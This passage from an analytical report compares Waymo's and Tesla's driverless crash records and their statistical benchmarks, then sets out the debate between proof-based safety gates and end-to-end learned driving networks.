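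Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would barely be enough to rule out that rate. The national rate also includes deaths on rural roads and motorways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets.

### Waymo's crash comparison

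Waymo has enough miles to compare injuries. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
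| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of total driving in the same counties. Waymo then adjusts them for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5.2. Without the adjustment, a robotaxi with four crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers, even though it crashes less often than they would in the same places.

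Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. When a Waymo and another car collide, Waymo's total includes only the Waymo's miles, while the human total includes the miles of every car. Comparing Waymo's rate with the human rate of 1.9 would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

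The injury benchmark includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction, the human rate falls to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction relative to it falls from 82% to 74%, so Waymo still has an advantage. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

Waymo's percentages imply only three serious-injury crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, against 58 expected from human drivers. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.8 for a count of three, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time. Counting three omitted crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 90%.

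Results for single cities can be weaker than they look. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human benchmark in both. In Los Angeles, the rule of three excludes rates above 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, with only 8.6 million miles, it excludes only rates above 0.35, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta result could easily be luck.

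The size of the benefit also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, a reduction of 96%. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A following-distance rule can prevent a Waymo from hitting the car ahead but not from being hit from behind, and the published totals do not separate the two.

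### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's researchers designed the comparison, but journals have peer-reviewed their methods and the company publishes the data needed to repeat the calculation. The most recent peer-reviewed paper, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles, which is less than half of the current mileage.

Analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so the comparison cannot show how they would perform on an unfamiliar rural road. It also includes almost no driving in snow. It covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about the freeway faults behind two of Waymo's 2026 recalls. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night.

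The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a careful driver might want a tougher comparison. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that allow a rough estimate, in which alcohol, distraction and fatigue are involved in at most 54% of fatal crashes. If the same share applied to serious injuries and all those crashes disappeared, the benchmark would fall from 58 to about 27, still nine times Waymo's count.

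Waymo's cars are also newer than average. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90% when compared with people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Together, these checks make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same city streets, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker.

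### Tesla's robotaxi record

Tesla's driverless fleet had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September 2026, according to Motorhead, with 24 reported crashes. Nine of these were in August and six in September. Motorhead calls this a surge, but mileage grew faster than crashes. Before the July claim, the fleet had about eight crashes in 380,000 miles, or 21 per million. Afterwards it had about 16 in 1.6 million miles, or 10 per million. There were too few crashes to establish a trend, but the rates give no evidence that the cars were getting worse.

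The 24 crashes also cannot show that the cars are less safe than human drivers, which is the claim in Motorhead's title. NHTSA requires companies to report minor contacts that a human driver would rarely report to the police. Among Waymo's reported crashes that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Injury crashes are a fairer measure, but even they can include events such as driving over a pothole. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a car that hit one in Dallas at about 29 mph (47 km/h), after which a passenger reported seeking medical care. This may be the one driverless injury crash that Motorhead mentions. If there were no others, the 95% range for Tesla's driverless injury rate is about 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is well inside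 that range, so the data cannot show which fleet is safer.

Tesla's record also includes robotaxi crashes in which a remote employee was driving the car. These are evidence about the whole service, but not about how well the network steers. Motorhead found five such crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing safety monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a July filing that classifies one crash as a remote-operator collision.

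The much larger record of supervised FSD is even harder to interpret, because a human driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused. Motorhead also reports that the share of non-highway miles rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, and city streets have more crashes per mile. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in NHTSA's records, but redactions limit what the public can learn about the causes. Some of Tesla's robotaxi reports, including the pothole case, do have public descriptions.

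### Why the two fleets are not an experiment

People often cite the two companies' records as evidence for or against a type of software. The fleets differ in too many other ways:

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Driverless service area | Pre-mapped roads, mainly in five urban areas | Parts of six cities in Texas and Florida |
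| Remote staff | Advise the car | Can also drive it |

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the six driverless cities and the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars still have a safety driver. Service is often limited to outlying areas, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. These areas may have lower crash rates than city centres. Paying passengers had travelled 2.5 million miles by July, but only 380,000 of those were without a safety monitor.

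If Waymo has fewer crashes than Tesla, the reason could be lidar, maps, years of extra development or a better network. Both companies use learned drivers trained as a whole, so their records cannot show whether a physics-based planner would do better than either.

A controlled experiment would install two planners in identical cars and assign the cars at random to the same streets. If one planner had Waymo's current injury rate and the other a rate 20% lower, each would have to drive about 415 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence.

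### What a software update does to old miles

A fleet's crash record applies to the software that was driving at the time. An update may improve the car in most situations but create a new fault in one, as with the August 2025 update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall. Strictly, the mileage count used in the rule of three should therefore restart at zero after each update.

Waymo's comparison combines all its software releases, because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Combining them can hide a bad release. If an update raised the serious-injury crash rate of Waymo's cars about 20-fold, to that of human drivers, the fleet would have 1.6 such crashes on average in the first two weeks, over about eight million miles. There would be a 19% chance of none, and the combined record would still look excellent.

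Hardware changes have the same effect. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, as described in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Miles driven by Tesla's Model Y robotaxis are only indirect evidence about the Cybercab.

Old miles still have some value if most of the system stays the same, but how much depends on what else engineers know. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, who has studied the problem with colleagues, argues that engineers should realistically ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already had. For example, suppose a fleet's death rate is either 0.1 or 3 per 100 million miles, and the fleet drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who was 90% confident in the lower rate should now be 99% confident. Initial confidence of 50% should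 rise to 95%, and 10% should rise to only 67%.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Initial confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the car carries passengers. Developers assemble this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo divides hazards into groups, sets acceptance criteria for each group, and evaluates every new software release against those criteria before putting it on the road.

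Several methods together can support the claim that a robotaxi will not hit a pedestrian who steps into the road, because each checks something another assumes. A proof or runtime monitor can support the claim that the car will brake in time once it has detected the person. Tests on recorded sensor data estimate how often and how early the car detects people. Simulation covers thousands of variations in speed, light and position, and runs on a test track check whether the simulator is realistic.

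Simulation can also provide evidence about deaths that road mileage cannot yet supply. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the reconstructions include only human drivers' crashes, so they cannot reveal mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

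Four standards cover different parts of the argument:

- ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake computer.
- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that cannot see through glare.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of AI components, including the data that developers use to train and test them.
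- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, but does not set a maximum crash rate.

Road data then test the safety case. Waymo's cars have been in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. If a later release had seven more such crashes within a few months, its developers would have to find out which part of the safety case was wrong, even if the overall rate was still far below the human rate.

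## The argument over which approach should carry safety

A safety case can combine proofs, tests and road records, but developers still have to decide which part of the driving system takes priority when the outputs of different parts conflict. Some researchers want that part to be small, based on physics and mathematically proved. Tesla relies on one large network and argues that fixed modules and rules would make the car drive worse. Waymo, General Motors and Mobileye take positions in between.

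### The argument for physical models

Researchers in AI safety developed the first position as part of a larger proposal. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described "guaranteed safe AI", which needs a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The result can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible. Later that year David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, applied a narrow version to cars. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wants formal proofs throughout the world's infrastructure, supported him. Put together, their argument is:

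1. Testing cannot cover every situation a car may meet.
2. A proof can cover every situation in a defined set, given a model.
3. Adequate models of vehicle motion exist.
4. Engineers can put bounds on what the models leave uncertain, such as sensor errors.
5. Therefore a component that engineers have proved safe should have the final say over steering and braking.

Almost everyone accepts that testing is incomplete, but people disagree about how much this matters. Omohundro accepts that test results give a real statistical bound if the tests resemble the conditions of use. He worries about an attacker, who searches for the one input that fails, as the designers of the road patches did. Another participant in the debate replied that even chip designers, whose designs are purely digital, formally verify small parts and test the rest. Proving one division circuit correct took 7.5 hours of computing.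 Supporters of proof answer that this has to be done only once, and that later proofs can take the result as given.

In a 2024 critique of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally checked that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Removing every software fault would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

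Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to predict the world in detail. The equations for a weight on a spring show that its total energy stays constant, which limits how far it can swing. Nobody has to calculate the weight's path to find that limit. The invariant for following distance works the same way. This is a good answer to the complaint that the future is too complicated to compute, but it doesn't show that the equations describe the real car.

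Omohundro also argues, from Gödel's completeness theorem, that any safety property a system has must have a proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every world the axioms allow. If the axioms allow roads on which a car would crash, no proof of its safety exists, even if the car is safe on real roads.

Dickson points out that even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Omohundro proposes tamper-resistant hardware and secure records of how each machine was built and maintained. These could establish that a car runs the verified software, but they would reveal less about how worn its tyres are.

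The claim about motion is well supported for ordinary driving on dry roads. Omohundro defends it more broadly, arguing that known physics already accounts for everything in everyday life. One critic replied that engineers rarely start from fundamental physics and instead measure what they need and add generous margins. This is how engineers treat the grip of a wet road. They measure it rather than derive it from particle physics, then assume a low value. The proof then applies to more roads, but cars must leave longer gaps.

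Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easy to produce within a few years, and AI systems now prove far harder theorems than those about following distance. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proving, but expected it to help much less with modelling the world and measuring its current state, and proofs about driving still depend on both.

### Can engineers bound what the model leaves out?

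Manheim would treat perception like any other component that can fail, with measured error rates, error detection and redundancy. Suppose a proof shows that the car cannot cause a crash while its assumptions about perception, brakes and computers all hold. Every crash it causes must then involve at least one broken assumption, so

rate of crashes caused ≤ sum of the rates at which each assumption breaks

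Unlike multiplying failure rates, this works even if the failures are related.

It is difficult to show that the assumptions break rarely enough. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 4.8 million miles. To guarantee a lower rate, the assumptions must together break less often than that. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 14 million miles without a broken assumption, as many as testing the crash rate directly would take.

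The bound also counts every broken assumption as a crash. The lane detector in the earlier contract example could break its contract about once a second without causing a crash, so the bound for that car would be correct but useless. Engineers can tighten the bound by proving that the car tolerates brief errors, so that only persistent ones count.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that anyone can guarantee the perception rate. He considers uncertainty in familiar conditions a solved problem. In unfamiliar conditions, the software must first recognise that something is new, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that a network's internal representation will separate the new from the known. He concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved. Manheim agrees in general but thinks building a car that does not cause crashes is a narrower task. He adopted Dietterich's suggestion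 to call the goal provable safety "modulo assumptions", so that researchers can measure progress by how far they shrink the assumptions.

Engineers seeking similar guarantees for aircraft face the same difficulty. Quanta Magazine (2024) quotes Dragos Margineantu, Boeing's chief technologist for AI, whose project seeks guarantees for lining an aircraft up with a runway and checking that the runway is clear. He says one of the biggest challenges is determining the uncertainty in the estimates, because most errors involve things people wrongly think they know.

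Dickson also doubts that a probabilistic guarantee is worth much unless it is very close to certainty, and he asked for a counterexample. A DNA synthesiser that makes a dangerous virus 1% of the time is unacceptable, but cars are a counterexample, because a fleet guaranteed to injure half as many people per mile as human drivers do would be a great improvement.

### How much of driving the proved rules cover

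Manheim's proposal takes its definition of safe driving from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). He first wrote that if all cars followed the RSS rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, the most persistent critic in the debate that followed, called this plainly false because the road may be more slippery than the car assumes, the software may misread the layout, or an obstruction may force the car off the marked road. Habryka also said the rules did not mention pedestrians. After others pointed out that they do, he objected that the rules cover pedestrians only briefly and assume that pedestrians follow the rules too.

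Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out in front of a car. He argued that no driver can prevent every collision, so a safe driver is one who does not create foreseeable danger. Habryka was right about the original sentence, because the proofs also depend on the brakes and the road. The corrected claim is more defensible, but it depends on what counts as causing a crash. Another commenter asked who is to blame when a car skids on oil from an overturned truck, or on ice that the city failed to salt, which cannot be determined from rules about how vehicles should respond to one another.

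Manheim would apply the rules to a learned driver by putting a simpler, proved program between the network and the controls. One commenter predicted that such a gate would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or permit actions nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that the gate would mostly have to limit speed. In the *AUTOAGENTO* simulations, checking each path against rules reduced the number of completed routes by less than the commenter's prediction would suggest, but it did not prevent every collision.

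Omohundro wants gates to enforce precise but coarse safety criteria, which is a more modest aim than the debate sometimes suggests. He says formal methods might someday help with problems such as working out how cars should navigate cities.

A gate also needs information about what is on the road. *Certified Control* proposes a monitor that does no perception. The main controller must supply evidence that its proposed action is safe, such as cryptographically signed sensor readings, and the monitor checks that evidence. Checking evidence is usually much easier than finding it, so the monitor can be small enough to verify. For example, the controller might submit laser readings from across the lane, spaced too closely for a person to stand between them. The monitor would only have to check the spacing and the distances. Signatures prevent the controller from inventing readings, but they cannot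 correct readings that were wrong when the sensor made them, like those the small racing car got from shiny walls. Supplying such evidence would be harder for a camera-only car.

### The argument for one learned network

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, presents the case for end-to-end learning. Ashok Elluswamy leads Tesla's AI team and gave versions of this talk in February and June. His argument is:

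1. Fixed interfaces between perception, prediction and planning discard information that the car needs.
2. Good driving involves too many judgements to write down as rules.
3. A network drives better as it learns from more data, including in rare situations.
4. Therefore a single network should turn sensor data into steering and acceleration.

To illustrate lost information, Elluswamy shows a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road and another backing away from geese that are standing still. A bird's leg movement helps show whether it intends to cross. In a modular system, engineers would have to decide in advance to detect that movement and pass it to the planner. The Tempe crash is a more serious example of the same problem, because the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when it changed the pedestrian's label.

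However, modular systems can pass on more than labels. Suppose a detector is 30% sure that a shape is a pedestrian. If the interface passes on only objects above 50%, the planner receives nothing, but if it passes on the probability, the planner can slow down. Elluswamy accepts that engineers can do this, but says it doesn't work well in practice. He gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much information an improved interface would still lose.

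To show why rules are hard to write, he gives the example of a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on the puddle, the traffic and how far ahead the road is visible. Teslarati quotes him as calling such choices "mini-trolley problems" and saying that networks trained on human driving learn human values. But he also says that some people drive dangerously for fun, so Tesla cannot copy everyone. Developers must select which driving to learn from or add penalties for bad outcomes. In February, he said that training in Tesla's simulator penalises collisions and can use explicit collision checks, which are themselves hand-written rules.

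It is often much easier to write a rule that rejects dangerous choices than one that makes good choices. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s needs four seconds in the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and must allow for a hidden car approaching at 20 m/s. The two cars would close at 30 m/s, so the manoeuvre needs 120 metres of visibly clear road. The network could decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding, and a separate program could forbid the manoeuvre if the clear distance is too short.

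The argument about data relies heavily on Tesla's fleet. Elluswamy estimates that the cars can produce 500 years of driving data a day. At that rate, a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 years of driving would appear about 18 times a year. He also says that Tesla first released the software in China without any Chinese training data, and he shows videos of it driving on narrow mountain roads. Selected videos are weak evidence of reliability, but they show that the network can handle some roads unlike those it trained on.

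More data does not ensure that a network learns the right causes. Elluswamy roughly estimates that Tesla's network reduces two billion pieces of input to two commands, and he warns that it could learn to brake for moving branches. Codevilla and colleagues saw performance fall in one condition when they doubled their data. Their networks were far smaller than Tesla's, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not that it persists at Tesla's scale.

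### Tesla's answer to the verification problem

In June, Elluswamy asked what proof there is that an end-to-end system will always work. His first answer was that the network can produce outputs besides its commands, including detected vehicles, road boundaries, a 3D reconstruction of the scene and written reasoning. If the car makes a mistake at a closed road, engineers can check whether the network recognised the closure. He described this as a way to make guarantees about rare situations.

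These intermediate outputs are useful for finding faults, but they guarantee little. Elluswamy said in February that developers can use them in training and detach them while the car drives, so they need not affect its driving. A system can also produce a correct intermediate output alongside a dangerous plan, as TransFuser++ did in Fail2Drive.

His second answer is a simulator that is itself a neural network. It predicts the next images from all eight cameras, given the current images and the driving network's commands. The driving network then uses the predicted images to choose its next commands, which makes the test closed-loop. Engineers can replay an old failure with new software or alter a scene, such as by making another car cut in. In one replay, the newer software gave more room to a pedestrian whom an earlier version had passed too closely.

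Elluswamy says engineers can verify the two networks independently because they train them differently and the simulator can use information that the driver lacks. But he also says both can learn from the same recordings, so a hazard missing from those recordings could be missing from both the driver's training and its test. The simulator also makes visible mistakes. In the replay with the pedestrian, a stop sign had disappeared. Elluswamy reasonably considered this unimportant for that test, but in a large set of automated tests, people might not notice a missing detail that does matter.

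Each car also runs copies of the network on two processors, which check each other. This protects against a failed processor, but two identical networks given the same images will usually make the same mistake.

Elluswamy calls evaluation the most difficult problem in self-driving because a car may drive safely for a year and then have one failure that stops the programme. He reports that, over ten billion miles, driving with FSD is twice as safe as driving manually, but that figure is for supervised driving.

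### Waymo, General Motors and Mobileye

In August 2026 Waymo accepted much of Tesla's case for learning. The company had found its early collection of specialised modules impossible to maintain at scale, and now prefers a few large models that learn what is relevant from data. But it rejects using a single network to turn pixels into steering, and considers its separate checking layer non-negotiable. That layer uses reinforcement learning among other techniques, so a proof about the physical limits it enforces would not show that it always applies them correctly.

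In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Neither Axios nor Waymo's post gives the test results behind this claim. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with Waymo's long record and make entry harder for newer rivals.

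Pratik Agarwal, director of onboard autonomy at General Motors, argues for a mixture of modular and end-to-end design. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) rates modular systems as easier to validate but poor at handling new situations, and end-to-end systems as the reverse. He thinks adding guardrails to an end-to-end network makes it safer but leaves it hard to inspect. In GM's design, a shared network processes the sensor data, and a decoder turns the result into readable objects and maps. The planner receives both these objects and maps and the shared network's internal values, and guardrails then check the planned path.

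This design avoids the information loss that Elluswamy objects to, because the planner is not limited to the labelled objects. But if the guardrails use objects decoded from the same shared network, they may miss the same obstacles as the planner. Agarwal supports his ratings with reasoning, not measurements. GM also has a commercial reason to favour reusable parts, since it wants to use one system for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars.

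Mobileye's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) argues that end-to-end AI can drive adaptively but is hard to interpret, validate or modify for different countries. Mobileye prefers separate layers and several independent kinds of sensor. It sells driving systems to carmakers, and the article also promotes a product that lets them adjust a car's driving style, which is easier when a separate module makes the driving decisions. Mobileye has also proposed an industry "safety seal" that would help protect carmakers from liability that Mobileye considers unwarranted.

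Tesla also has a commercial interest, because it has sold millions of cars without lidar, and Elluswamy told his June audience to buy a Tesla. Commercial interests do not make any of these arguments wrong.

### What the two sides disagree about

Experiments could settle some of the dispute, including whether removing fixed interfaces improves driving enough to justify the harder verification, and whether an independent check catches most of a network's mistakes without stopping the car too often. A company could run the same planner in simulation with and without the check, then publish the number of collisions and completed trips for both. It could also record how often the check intervened on the road and how often those interventions were correct. The accounts from Tesla, Waymo, GM and Mobileye contain no such figures.

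The disagreement over how much evidence is enough would remain even with better data. Omohundro argues that developers should not expose the public to a system whose safety they cannot provably bound. Elluswamy compares the car with human drivers, none of whom could meet Omohundro's standard. A stricter standard could prevent deaths caused by undiscovered faults, but it could also delay cars that would have saved lives. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that safety measures with uncontrolled costs would keep self-driving cars from reaching millions of people.

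The two standards also address different threats. Omohundro worries about people or AI systems that would use cars for murder, extortion or blocking roads. A fault that ordinary traffic triggers once in a billion miles barely affects the crash rate, but an attacker who discovers it may be able to trigger it every day. Tesla's mileage, even if accurate, reveals little about that risk. Manheim accepts that some attacks will remain possible, and notes that people do not blame a human driver when someone has removed a stop sign.

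Some criticisms from each side do not fit the other's system well. Waymo criticises networks that output only steering commands, but the network Elluswamy describes has many readable outputs. Elluswamy criticises hand-designed modules and rules, although Waymo has largely replaced its own modules with large learned models. The clearest remaining difference is whether a separate component can veto the network's plan.

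People also compare proofs about motion with failures of perception. The theorem about following distance assumes that the car knows where the obstacle is, so the crashes in Mountain View and Tempe and the FSD crashes in poor visibility do not refute it. The theorem also does not show that a physics-based controller would have avoided those crashes with the same information. A fair comparison would give both kinds of planner the same sensor data, including data in which the obstacle is hard to detect or missing.
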